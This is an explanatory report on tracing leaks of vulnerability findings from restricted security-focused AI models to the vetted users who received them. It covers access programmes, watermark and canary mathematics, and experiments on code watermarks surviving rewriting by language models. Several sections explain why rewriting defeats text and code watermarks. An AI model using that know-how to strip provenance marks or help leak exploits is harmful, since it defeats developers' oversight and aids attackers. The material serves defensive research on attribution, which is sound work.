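# Tracing leaks from restricted AI models when knowledge leaves instead of text

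## What a vetted user can pass on, and what tracing has to show

A restricted model is an AI model that its developer offers only to approved organisations or people, known as vetted users. In 2026 the main examples are models that are very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. A vetted user can still pass the model's answers to someone else, so developers have reason to want a way to trace a leak to its source. Some of the best-known tracing tools depend on recognising the model's own text or code when it appears elsewhere. These tools have much less to detect when users write new code from what they learned from the model, or simply tell someone where the flaw is.

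### Flaws, exploits and the wait for a patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do what its developers never intended, such as crashing a machine remotely or taking control of it. An exploit is code, or a series of steps, that uses the flaw. A proof of concept is code that shows someone can trigger the flaw; researchers often share it with defenders before a fix is out. A patch is a change to the program that removes the flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that the program's developers do not yet know about.

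Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress update from May, describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a vulnerability in wolfSSL, an encryption library that runs on billions of devices, and built an exploit for it. The exploit would let an attacker forge certificates, the digital documents browsers use to check that a website is genuine, and so host a fake bank site that looked legitimate to any visitor. wolfSSL now has a patch for the vulnerability.

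Knowledge of a software flaw is more useful to an attacker before everyone has installed the fix, so those who know of the flaw often agree to keep it secret until a fix is ready, an arrangement called an embargo. The industry's convention, which Anthropic also follows, is to publish a new vulnerability 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. Patches can take a long time. By 22 May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects (programs whose code anyone can read, often looked after by volunteers), but it knew of only 75 patches. Some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly.

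### Who gets access

A model that helps a security team find and fix a flaw can also help a criminal exploit it. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives this as the reason the company's generally available models block most security work. The April launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Anthropic decided against general release because it did not yet have safeguards that would reliably block the most dangerous outputs, and gave the model to defenders first.

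It did so through Project Glasswing. The launch partners were eleven outside organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in over 15 countries, each of which had to meet security requirements first. The partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026).

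On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a wider Cyber Verification Program with three tiers, whose current rules appear in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Defense Access is open to organisations and individuals, including independent researchers and people who hunt bugs for rewards. Red Team Access is for organisations whose staff carry out authorised attacks as tests, and allows up to 75 approved users. Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews applicants together with the US government. Glasswing's members are moving into that tier. All three tiers include Mythos 5.2, the version released in November, with safeguards that loosen from one tier to the next. Restricted access therefore covers a much wider group in December than it did in April, when only a short list of organisations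 had it.

OpenAI took a broader approach from the start. It opened its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of what approval changes. When asked for a proof of concept for an already published flaw, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused or offered a harmless substitute, while the same model under trusted access produced a working exploit script, a vulnerable server to test it on and a file of instructions. OpenAI's newest model of this kind, GPT-6 Cyber, has had a narrower release. Since 5 November it has been available to a select group of customers in the Red tier of the company's Daybreak security programme, with the rest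 of that tier to follow, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026).

### What counts as a leak

The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that Glasswing's partners could at first share their findings only within the programme and with Anthropic, not with other defenders. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* carries an Anthropic spokesperson's statement to Reuters that there had never been a specific Glasswing non-disclosure agreement, but that partners asked for confidentiality at the outset and the agreements they signed included it. They presumably asked because many of them were searching their own products.

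In May 2026 Anthropic loosened the terms so that partners may share their findings with security teams at other companies, industry bodies, regulators and government agencies, open-source maintainers, the press and the public. Partners must still follow the norms of responsible disclosure. According to The Next Web, these include allowing reasonable time for patching and limiting detail that would help someone build a weapon. Anthropic said the programme had matured and that wider sharing would do more for defence. It was also under pressure to loosen the terms. Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone's on notice* quotes a letter from Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, objecting to any contract that keeps an organisation from warning others of urgent risks.

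The change matters for tracing because the terms determine what counts as a leak. Suppose an engineer at a partner bank calls the maintainer of an open-source library to describe a flaw that Mythos found in it. In April, that call might have broken the bank's agreement. Since May, the programme has been meant to encourage such calls. Describing the flaw to a broker who sells exploits to criminals is a leak under either version of the terms. Disclosure to a newspaper is harder to classify. A general warning to a reporter is now acceptable, but sending the same reporter a working exploit before the flaw is patched probably is not.

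Under the October rules, Anthropic also treats coordinated disclosure that a user carries out independently as ordinary internal use. A security firm needs separate approval to use the model on behalf of clients. The usual arrangement is a managed service, in which clients receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, never the model's raw output. A firm that skipped the approval would be in breach even if all its clients were hospitals acting in good faith.

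An investigator must show more than that a finding passed through an organisation. The organisation may have told the maintainer, a regulator and two competitors, all within the rules, and one of them may have leaked it. Each permitted disclosure enlarges the access set, which is everyone known to have had the finding before it appeared outside.

### A fictional case

Suppose a developer gives a restricted model to 50 vetted organisations, about as many as Glasswing had in its first weeks. For at least one of them, the model finds a flaw in a file-sharing server, a program that companies run so that staff and clients can exchange documents. Someone reports the flaw to the server's vendor. Six weeks later, before any patch is available, attackers use the same flaw to steal files from companies that run the server.

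The missing patch is not unusual after six weeks, since the customary period is 90 days. But six weeks is longer than the 30 days of data retention that Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives as the default requirement for its Mythos models, and some customers with an existing exemption can have no retention at all. At the Specialized Access limit of 25 approved users each, 50 organisations could give up to 1,250 people direct access to the model, not counting the vendor's staff or the people whom the finders were free to warn.

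### Five forms in which a finding can leave

Two words keep apart what a leaker might pass on. An artifact is a concrete output of the model that someone can copy, such as a report, a script or exploit code. An insight is what the artifact teaches, for instance where a flaw lies and why an attacker can exploit it, in whatever words. One finding about the file-sharing server could leave a vetted organisation in any of these forms:

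| Form | What the recipient gets | What remains of the artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Exact output | The model's report or exploit code, unchanged | All of it |
| Edited output | The same report or code after someone has altered it | Part of its wording or code |
| Reimplementation | A new exploit, written from the insight without copying | No copied code, though the same flaw and perhaps the same line of attack |
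| Spoken or written insight | An explanation of which check the server omits and what follows from that | None of its wording; only its meaning |
| Bare fact | Word that this server has a serious flaw | Only the product's name |

Further down the table, the user passes on less of the original and the recipient has more work to do. A recipient who gets working code can use it that day, while one who hears only that the server has a flaw must still find the flaw. That second recipient does know where to focus, though, and may have their own capable AI model to search with.

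How much a bare fact helps an attacker depends on how specific it is. Anthropic announced in April that Mythos Preview had found flaws in every major browser, which gives an attacker almost no idea where to look. For many unpatched flaws, Anthropic also published a cryptographic hash of the details, a short string computed from a text that lets the company prove later what it knew in April without revealing the text now. A remark that one particular file-sharing server has a hole in its login code would narrow an attacker's search to that code.

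Leaked knowledge may change form before investigators recover it. A vetted user might explain the flaw to a friend over dinner, and the friend might write an exploit and sell it. Responders to the attack would then recover a reimplementation, even though the user passed on only an insight and the person who wrote the code never had access to the model.

Rewriting is no sign of guilt either, because legitimate users do it all the time. The security firm's staff turn raw output into a report for a client, and the client's engineers turn the report into a test. Some people see a restricted model's findings without using the model directly. Mythos has been available since August inside Claude Security, a scanning product, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted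 Security Audits* explains that the product's users receive only certain outputs, such as the vulnerability or a patch.

### What attribution has to show

Developers have three main tools for tracing leaks. A watermark is a statistical pattern in generated text or code that a detector with the right key can find. A canary is a planted item unique to one recipient, so if it turns up elsewhere, it points to that recipient. A usage log is the developer's record of each prompt, who sent it and when, and the model's response.

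Attribution means showing that a leak occurred and which vetted user it came from. This requires proof of origin (the material came from the restricted model), proof of route (it passed through this user and not another), and proof that no one outside simply found the same flaw independently, which security researchers call a bug collision.

When the exact output turns up, investigators tend to get these proofs together. In the file-sharing case, a watermark in the attackers' code would be good evidence that it came from the model. It would also count heavily against independent discovery of that code, since someone working alone would have no reason to produce the pattern. A canary in the same file would show the route it took, but not whether the user passed it on deliberately, had it stolen or gave it to someone entitled to have it.

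When an insight leaks, showing that a vetted user had it does not show that the attackers got it from that user. The flaw is in the server, where others can find it too, and two people who understand it will describe it in much the same way whether or not one learned it from the other. A log may show that an organisation had the finding on a certain day, which makes a leak from there possible, but the attackers could have found the flaw with a different model or by hand. Independent discovery is a realistic possibility. VulnCheck, a security company that examined Anthropic's public record of its findings, notes that flaws found by AI already contribute to collisions, in which several researchers report the same flaw.

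An investigator can be certain about one part of a leak and still not know another. If several of the 50 organisations scanned the same server, the model may have given them all the same finding, and the investigator could be sure of its origin without knowing its route. Or an engineer at one of them may have found the flaw by hand the year before and sold it. The investigator would then have the right person but wrongly trace the flaw to the model, and the developer's terms for model output might not cover the sale. If exactly one organisation leaked, an investigator with only the attack and the list of vetted organisations would have a one-in-fifty chance of guessing the route.

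## The mathematics of marks and meaning

Most text watermarks are encoded in a model's choice of words, which rewriting changes. Information theory limits how much of the mark can survive a rewrite and sets a minimum for how much text a detector needs.

### The green-list test

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each one it calculates a score for every entry in its vocabulary, typically 50,000 or more, turns the scores into probabilities and draws an entry at random. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, hid a mark in that random draw. For each new token, their software takes four steps:

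1. It puts the previous token through a hash function, which turns it into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same token.
2. It uses that number to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list.
3. It adds a small bonus to the score of every green token.
4. It draws the next token using the adjusted probabilities.

A common word may be green after one token and red after another, so readers see no pattern. Anyone who knows the hash function can rebuild the lists from the text, without running the model, and count the green tokens. If the developer keeps the function secret, nobody else can run the test.

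The test compares the green count with what chance would produce:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, g is the number of green ones, and γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Text written without the lists will contain about γT green tokens. The square root is the standard deviation, the usual size of chance variation around that figure, so z is the number of standard deviations by which g exceeds γT. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a threshold of 4, which unmarked text passes about 3 times in 100,000.

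With half the vocabulary green (γ = 0.5), three invented cases come out as follows:

| Text | Tokens (T) | Green tokens (g) | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output, copied | 200 | 150 (75%) | 7.1 |
| A rewrite of the same length | 200 | 104 (52%) | 0.6 |
| One sentence of insight, in the model's own words | 20 | 15 (75%) | 2.2 |

The copied output is far over the threshold. The rewrite has only four more green tokens than chance predicts, and about three in ten unmarked texts would score at least as high. At 52% green, a text would need 10,000 tokens to reach a z of 4. The single sentence has the same share of green tokens as the original, but it is too short, because at 75% green the detector needs at least 64 tokens. About one in fifty unmarked passages of the sentence's length would match it.

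A rewrite at 52% green still contains some copying. A token's colour depends on the token before it, so the mark survives only where the rewrite keeps both tokens side by side. If the kept pairs are still 75% green and the rest are 50% green, the rewrite kept about 16 of the 200 pairs.

Light editing does much less damage. In an example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, an attacker who knows the lists changes 200 tokens of an all-green 1,000-token text, choosing each change to lower the score as much as possible. The text still scores about 6.3. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) states that detection in schemes of this kind requires a long enough stretch of text that stays close to what the model produced.

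### Why code has less room for a mark

Kirchenbauer and colleagues also tested the scheme on about 500 passages of news-style text, each 200 tokens long. The detector caught 98.4% of them. Most of the passages it missed had low entropy.

Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain a random choice is. If the possible tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over all of them. A choice between two equally likely tokens has one bit of entropy. If one token has a 99% probability and a single alternative has the other 1%, the entropy is about 0.08 bits. A watermark needs entropy because it works by steering choices between tokens that are each reasonably likely.

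Working code often gives a watermark few token choices to influence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of a standard loop that adds up the numbers in a list, where the first few symbols determine nearly all the rest. A human programmer would write the same line, and a watermark that pushed the model towards a different symbol might break the code. The green-list bonus is small enough that it rarely changes such near-certain tokens, so they carry almost no mark.

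Many newer watermarks are distortion-free: averaged over the secret keys, the marked model produces exactly the same mix of outputs as the unmarked one. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) points out that this type of mark cannot be detected in the extreme case where the model has no freedom and always gives the same text in reply to a prompt.

Real models are often close to that. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025) measured Llama and Mistral models on routine tasks and found that one candidate had at least half the probability in over 90% of token choices. The paper also proved a limit for marks that score each token as yes or no, as the green list does. If λ is the highest probability that any one candidate may have, the best guaranteed gap between the average scores of marked and unmarked text is proportional to 1 − λ. Raising λ from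 0.5 to 0.95 cuts that gap to a tenth. Since z grows with the square root of the length, a detector would then need about 100 times as much text for the same confidence.

Better detectors recover some of the loss. *TTMark* (2026) scores tokens in pairs, which also uses the freedom left in the second token once the first is in place. In low-entropy text, this raises z by a factor of about √2, as much as doubling the text's length would. If the 20-token sentence got the full benefit, its score would rise from 2.2 to 3.2, still short of 4. *CORE-BREW* (2026) skips positions where a mark would need too large a push, and its developers accept that this may require longer text for reliable detection.

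Anthropic faces the same limit with the watermark it began adding to Claude's text in 2026. *How Claude’s text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the watermark as a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. It chooses between suitable words using numbers derived from a secret key in place of random numbers, rather than favouring a green list. The mark can appear in comments and other arbitrary wording within a program, but Anthropic expects a negligible effect on the code itself. A vulnerability report in prose should therefore carry more of the mark than the accompanying exploit.

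Even a clear watermark match does not by itself show that a text came from the restricted model. Claude Mythos 5.2 carries the watermark, but so do Anthropic's generally available models, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Anthropic describes the test as a measure of how likely it is that Claude had a part in the text. A match may not even show that the insight came from an AI. If an engineer found a flaw by hand, described it in Polish and asked Claude for an English translation, the whole report would be marked because Claude chose every English word.

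### The price of naming one user

Anthropic's mark contains nothing that identifies a user or an organisation. A developer could in principle build one that does, by hiding a different message in each customer's output, but that takes more freedom of choice than a plain mark. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Trade-Offs in Multi-Bit Watermarking of Stochastic Processes*, worked out how much. For a long text and a distortion-free mark, reliable decoding is possible when

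m ≤ α · 2^(TH)

where m is the number of different messages, α is the acceptable probability of a false alarm, T is the number of tokens and H is the average entropy per token in bits. TH is then the total freedom in the text.

Identifying one of 50 organisations takes log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. Keeping false alarms on unmarked text down to 3 in 100,000 takes another 15, so the text must allow about 20.7 bits of free choice. That requires about 41 tokens at half a bit per token, or nearly 260 at 0.08 bits per token. Both are best-case figures for text that nobody has altered.

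He and colleagues also give an exact formula for short texts. Suppose a small exploit has 1,000 versions, all equally likely to come from the model. At this false-alarm rate, even the best possible distortion-free mark would identify the right organisation about 6 times in 10,000. Reliable identification would need about 1.7 million equally likely versions.

Giving each organisation its own secret key also increases the amount of text needed, because an investigator would have to run 50 tests on every recovered text. If each test has a 3 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, the chance across all 50 is about 0.15%. Bringing that back down to 3 in 100,000 means raising the threshold from 4 to nearly 4.9, which takes more text to reach.

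### What a rewrite can carry

These limits apply to the model's own output. A separate argument covers a vetted user who understands the output and then writes something new. Let K be the secret key of the watermark, X the model's output, M its meaning and Y the new version. If the user writes Y from the meaning alone, the four form a chain in which each link depends only on the one before it:

K → X → M → Y

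Mutual information, written I(A; B), is the number of bits that knowing B tells someone about A. It is zero when the two are independent. The data-processing inequality is a theorem of information theory that applies to any chain like this one. Processing a signal can lose information about where it came from but can never add any, so

I(K; Y) ≤ I(K; M) ≤ I(K; X)

The rewrite can therefore contain no more information about the key than the meaning does. If the mark is only in the wording, the model would have conveyed the same meaning under any other key, so I(K; M) is zero and I(K; Y) must be zero too. The rewrite is then statistically independent of the key, and a detector examining it can do no better than guess.

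This result is much stronger than the low score in the table, because a z of 0.6 doesn't rule out that a more sensitive test would find the mark. If the rewriter really used only the meaning, no test will find it, however much computing power the investigator has. This is true whether Y is a program, a translation or a telephone call. Anthropic acknowledges that a complete rewrite with every word replaced removes its own mark.

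This argument applies only to the key, though, and leakers can leave other traces. If the vetted user writes the new exploit, that user's programming habits enter Y without passing through M. An analyst may be able to recognise them by comparing the exploit with other code by the same person. If the user only describes the flaw and a stranger writes the exploit, the code will show the stranger's habits.

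### Marks in the meaning

Under the inequality, a mark can survive only if it is in M. If the key influences what the model says as well as how it says it, I(K; M) is above zero and a faithful rewrite may preserve the mark.

*Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir, 2026) presents a mark of this kind, tested on images. The software generates several candidate pictures for the same prompt and sorts them into groups by content. A secret key then determines which candidate the user gets, without changing the overall mix of outputs. Cropping or compressing a picture changes nearly all its pixels but usually leaves it in the same group, so the mark tends to survive.

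The method needs candidates that differ in content. Yossef and colleagues call this variety semantic entropy and define it as −log of the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt fall within a chosen distance of each other in meaning. When every good answer means the same thing, that probability is 1 and the semantic entropy is zero. The method then can't use the key to choose between meanings, even if the wording varies a great deal.

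Their mark also works better on a collection than on a single item. The detector's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random marked sample above a random unmarked one, was 0.920 for one image and 1.000 for sets of ten. They prove that any method that selects among N independent candidates can detect single outputs at most N times as often as it raises false alarms. With 32 candidates and a false-alarm rate of 3 in 100,000, such a method would catch a single marked output at most about 0.1% of the time. The mark might suit a platform checking hundreds of pictures from one account, but it is little use to someone holding one leaked exploit.

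In *On the Information-Theoretic Limits of Latent-Space Watermarking Through Pretrained Generators*, Jeon, Lee and Lim (2026) study an adversary who generates a new version of the same underlying content. They use a simple mathematical model to calculate how large a message can survive one such regeneration. A leaked insight is a harder case than either paper's because it has so little content.

Suppose the fictional file-sharing server contains 131,072 functions, the small named blocks that make up a program, and that flaws come in 32 types. Identifying one function takes 17 bits, and identifying the type of flaw takes 5. The core of the insight, that this function has that type of flaw, is therefore 22 bits, less than three letters of ordinary computer text. Even a vague hint may reveal a good part of it. If 512 of the functions handle logins, a remark that the flaw is somewhere in the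 login code conveys 8 of the 22 bits.

A model that reports the flaw truthfully can't use the 22-bit insight to encode an organisation's name, even though naming one of 50 organisations takes only 5.6 bits. The server's programmers unintentionally fixed those 22 bits when they wrote the flawed function, so the model has no free choice in this part of the message and must give the same location and type to everyone who asks.

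The developer has some freedom when there are many true things to report. If the server had 64 flaws and the developer arranged for each of the 50 organisations to learn of a different one, the leaked flaw would point to an organisation however the leaker described it. One serious drawback is that each defender would remain unaware of flaws that the model could have shown it. Another is that an outsider might find one of the 64 independently, which would implicate an innocent organisation at a rate that the developer can neither set nor easily estimate. Planting invented details avoids the second problem, because nobody could find them by examining the server.

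### Where the premise fails

The chain holds only if Y is written from the meaning alone. People who rewrite code often have the original open beside them and keep more than its meaning. They may keep the order of the steps, an arbitrary number or a mistake.

Suppose the model's exploit for the file-sharing server and the attackers' program both pause for 700 milliseconds at the same point, where no pause is needed. The flaw cannot explain this match. If 100 values were equally plausible for such a pause, the match would provide about 6.6 bits of evidence that someone had worked from the model's code. A matching number that the server requires, such as the length of a field in a request, provides no such evidence, because anyone who attacked the same flaw would have to use it.

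In the notation of the chain, such leftovers are a direct route from X to Y that bypasses M. I(K; Y) can then exceed I(K; M), though it can never exceed I(K; X). An unnecessary pause in an exploit shows copying, but if all 50 organisations received the same exploit, it does not show who copied it. To show that, the developer would have had to give each organisation's copy a different pause, which would make the pause a canary.

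Some evidence suggests that ordinary rewriting falls short of the ideal. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier studies in which paraphrases often left some stretches of text intact or reduced its quality. In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) made up to 1,000 automatic edits to each text, then asked language models which of two starting texts each result had come from. The models chose correctly in all 4,555 tests, although a few cases needed a second or third, stronger model.

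That finding is weaker support than it sounds. The starting texts were essays, news articles and stories. Two stories written for the same prompt may have different plots, so a judge could match an edited story to its source by plot even if none of the original phrases remained. Two reports of the same flaw have no such difference in content. The edits also began from the full text, whereas a person who hears about a flaw over the telephone has no text to edit. The chain's premise holds almost exactly for that listener, but much less well for a programmer who has the model's file on the screen.

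### The impossibility result for strong watermarks

The data-processing argument concerns someone who discards the wording altogether. Zhang and colleagues proved a result about someone who starts from the marked output and wants an unmarked answer of the same quality. They call a watermark weak if it has to withstand only a specified set of changes, such as edits to a limited share of the words, and strong if it has to withstand any attacker with realistic computing power, unless the attacker accepts a clearly worse result.

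"Watermarks in the Sand" proves that strong watermarking is impossible under two assumptions. The first is that the attacker can judge how good an answer is. The second is that small changes to a good answer preserve its quality reasonably often, and that enough such changes can lead from one good answer to the others. An efficient attacker can then obtain an answer that is probably unmarked and at least as good as the original. This holds for every scheme, even when the attacker knows neither the key nor the scheme, and the attacker does not need a model as capable as the one that wrote the text.

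The reason is entropy. A detector with few false alarms must treat nearly all good answers as unmarked, or it would often flag text from people who had never used the model. An attacker therefore has many unmarked answers to reach when a prompt has many good ones. There are none when the prompt has a single right answer, but Zhang and colleagues note that the developer cannot mark such an answer either.

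How far the theorem applies in practice depends on its two assumptions, and Harel-Canada and colleagues cast doubt on both. They found that edited texts stayed traceable and that the best automatic judge of quality scored only 77% on F1, a standard measure of accuracy, against human verdicts. Attacks of this general kind succeeded about 26% of the time, or about 10% once human reviewers had rejected the damaged texts. Their experiments used prose, whose quality is a matter of opinion. Running a program shows whether it still works, so the first assumption, that quality can be judged, is probably safer for exploit code.

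The theorem does not rule out weak watermarks, which can still trace text that someone has copied or lightly edited. Developers of recent schemes tend to claim no more than that. *CORE-BREW* is designed for moderate edits, and its developers concede that aggressive rewriting can eventually destroy most token-level marks, including their own. *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* (2025) describes a similar restriction in watermarks built on error-correcting codes, which store a message with enough redundancy to repair damage. The codes tolerate a bounded number of changes, and the watermarks tolerate only changes that are independent of one another.

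Zhang and colleagues also stress that their attacker preserves the text's quality but need not preserve its meaning. If the prompt asks for an essay, the attacker succeeds by producing a different essay that would earn the same grade. Someone leaking a particular flaw has less freedom, because the new version must still be about the same function in the same server. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a leaker can hide which flaw leaked, and an investigator can still look for that flaw in the developer's usage logs.

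## Experiments on marks and coding style after rewriting

A rewriter who keeps only a program's meaning destroys any mark in its wording. But a language model rewriting a program has the marked code in its prompt and may keep more than the meaning, so only experiments can show how much of the mark survives. In 2026 several teams tested marks in code against rewriting, while others looked for traces that nobody had planted, such as a programmer's habits or a model's usual way of structuring a program.

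### A mark in names and code patterns

*Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (Choi, Gao and Duan, 2026) describes a mark that a developer can add after the model has written a program, using choices that don't affect what the program does. A programmer can write the same variable name as `file_size`, `fileSize`, `FileSize` or `FILE_SIZE`, so each name can carry two bits. The mark also uses eight pairs of equivalent code patterns, such as `a < b` and `b > a`, and each occurrence carries one bit. A secret key spreads a 24-bit message over these places, and longer programs hold several copies of each bit. The detector takes a majority vote on each bit, then uses an error-correcting code to repair some of the bits that the vote leaves wrong or uncertain.

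The 24-bit message is meant to identify the model, but it has about 16.8 million possible values, enough to give every customer a number. In a test on 1,750 Python files, the detector recovered the correct message from every marked file and raised no false alarms on the unmarked versions. But even the smallest files in the study averaged about 40 lines, and a short exploit may not contain enough names and patterns to hold the message.

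The mark withstands some editing. In medium-sized files with strong error correction, the detector read the message 97.6% of the time after software renamed eight variables. In the smallest files, with weaker correction, it read the message 1.6% of the time after the same edit.

Choi and colleagues then gave 250 marked files to each of five language models and told them to restructure the code without changing its behaviour:

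| Rewriting model | Files in which the mark survived | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 of 250 | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 of 250 | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1 of 250 | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 4 of 250 | 1.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82 of 250 | 32.8% |

They attribute the GPT-3.5-turbo result to incomplete rewriting, not to the mark itself. In the files where the mark survived, the model had often renamed only some variables, or had reorganised the program's steps but kept the original names. The stronger models chose new names and patterns throughout. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and much stronger models are available for rewriting code at the end of 2026.

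The paper also proves a version of the data-processing argument for code. If a rewriter's output depends only on what the program does, the detector has about a 1 in 16.8 million chance of recovering the message, the same as guessing.

For comparison, the team tested STONE, a green-list mark that a model adds to code as it writes. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector caught only 42.8% of marked programs even before anyone had changed them, probably because the programs were short exercises that gave the statistical test few tokens. Choi and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of mark, because a marked model also marks whatever it rewrites. But that helps only if the leaker rewrites the code with a model that has the same developer's mark, since another company's model would add its own mark or none.

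### Marks designed to survive rewriting

Two later designs try to tie the mark to features of a program that editing tends to leave alone. When a mark depends on the preceding tokens, renaming a variable makes the detector reconstruct the wrong lists for the tokens after it, even where those tokens have not changed. To address this, *SynMark* (Xu, Liu and Yin, 2026) instead uses a small neural network that sorts the code written so far into one of four categories, and the category determines which part of an 8-bit message the next token carries. The network is trained to put equivalent versions of a program in the same category. At detection, a second network gives less weight to tokens that editing has probably disturbed.

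Xu and colleagues report bit accuracy, the share of message bits that the detector gets right. Guessing would give 50%. On code from CodeLlama, accuracy was 88.5% before editing and 82.3% after software renamed every identifier, such as variable and function names. For DeepSeek-Coder, the figures were 87.0% and 83.8%. On code from a third model, OpenCoder, accuracy fell from 80.3% to 64.2% after one to three changes to elements such as loops and conditions. Adding comments or unused code made almost no difference.

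An investigator needs the whole eight-bit message to name a customer. If errors in the bits were independent, the whole message would be correct about 17% of the time at 80.3% accuracy per bit, and about 3% of the time at 64.2%. The errors probably aren't independent, so these are only rough estimates.

The SynMark paper gives no false-positive rate. SynMark's detector extracts a message from any program, marked or not, and Xu and colleagues measured its accuracy only on code they knew was marked. They also made all the edits with fixed rules, using the same types of edits as in training, and excluded complete regeneration of the code from the study. The results therefore don't show how well SynMark would work after a language model was told to rewrite the program.

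Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RoCoMark*, did run that test. Like the 24-bit mark, RoCoMark changes names and code patterns in a finished program, but one neural network chooses the changes and another reads them back. The new part is the training, in which a language model rewrote marked programs and the team trained the reading network to treat each program and its rewrite as alike. The team then gave the language model a record of which rewriting instructions had damaged the mark most, had it produce harsher ones, and trained the mark again against those.

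Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.5, GLM-5, MiMo-V2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash rewrote the code in the experiments. Each model followed four sets of instructions, which ranged from making small local changes to changing names, loops and the order of steps all at once. The team counted only rewrites that still passed the program's tests. Across the five models, the detector got 75.3% of the bits right and had an AUROC of 0.742, so it scored a marked rewrite above unmarked code about three times in four. Rewrites by GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash damaged the marks most.

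The results are clearest for MiMo-V2.5-Pro, where the detector caught 46.4% of the model's rewrites and wrongly flagged 4.6% of unmarked programs. Two older marks, RoSeMary and SrcMarker, had detection rates of 40.6% and 36.2% on the same rewrites, so the special training brought a modest gain. Training beyond the second round brought no further improvement.

A false-alarm rate of 4.6% is high if a match is used to accuse someone. The detection rate of 46.4% is about ten times the false-alarm rate, so finding the mark raises the odds that a program came from the marked source about tenfold. If an investigator expected 1 in 100 suspect programs to come from that source, a match would raise the probability to only about 9%. RoCoMark's message also has only four bits, or 16 possible values, and the detector always reads out one of them. If a developer had assigned all 16 to customers, the detector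 would link every program to one of them, even if the program had never been marked.

RoCoMark's 46.4% is consistent with the near-zero survival in the earlier table. The earlier detector had to recover 24 bits, while RoCoMark's had to recover only four, which a random guess gets right once in 16 tries. Two of RoCoMark's four sets of rewriting instructions may also have been fairly gentle. In tests on an early version, the detector recovered the whole message from 56.7% of rewrites under the mildest set and 30.9% under the harshest. The rewriting models also tended to keep some of the original code. In one example, RoCoMark had replaced one kind of loop with another, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash renamed the variables but kept the new loop.

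Every language model in these tests could read the marked program as it rewrote it. None of the three teams asked a person to study a program and then write a new one from memory, and none gave a rewriter only a description. The test programs were ordinary Python, mostly exercises and contest solutions, and included no exploits. RoCoMark's rewriters also had to keep each function's name and inputs, which someone writing a new exploit need not do. The survival rates therefore apply to edited output and are probably too high for a reimplementation. A programmer working from memory may still keep an odd name or an unusual sequence of steps, but these experiments don't measure how often that happens.

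### Recognising a programmer

Code stylometry identifies a program's author by their habits in naming things, laying out code and breaking up a task. A classifier learns from programs by known people, then picks the most likely author of a new program from that group. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues, 2025) lists several earlier results: 97% accuracy among 30 authors in 2006, 92% among 1,600 in 2015 and 92.3% among 8,903 in 2021. The methods improved over those 15 years, which may be partly why accuracy stayed high as the groups grew. Much of the code came from Google Code Jam, a contest that gives researchers several programs by each entrant, all written alone.

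Classifiers that identify programmers from their code do worse with fewer samples. *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (2025) tested general-purpose language models on this task. According to Bisztray and colleagues, GPT-4 in that test picked the right programmer from more than 500 in 65–69% of cases, with one code sample from each. They also cite an experiment in which deliberate changes to the code misled two leading classifiers in 99% of attempts.

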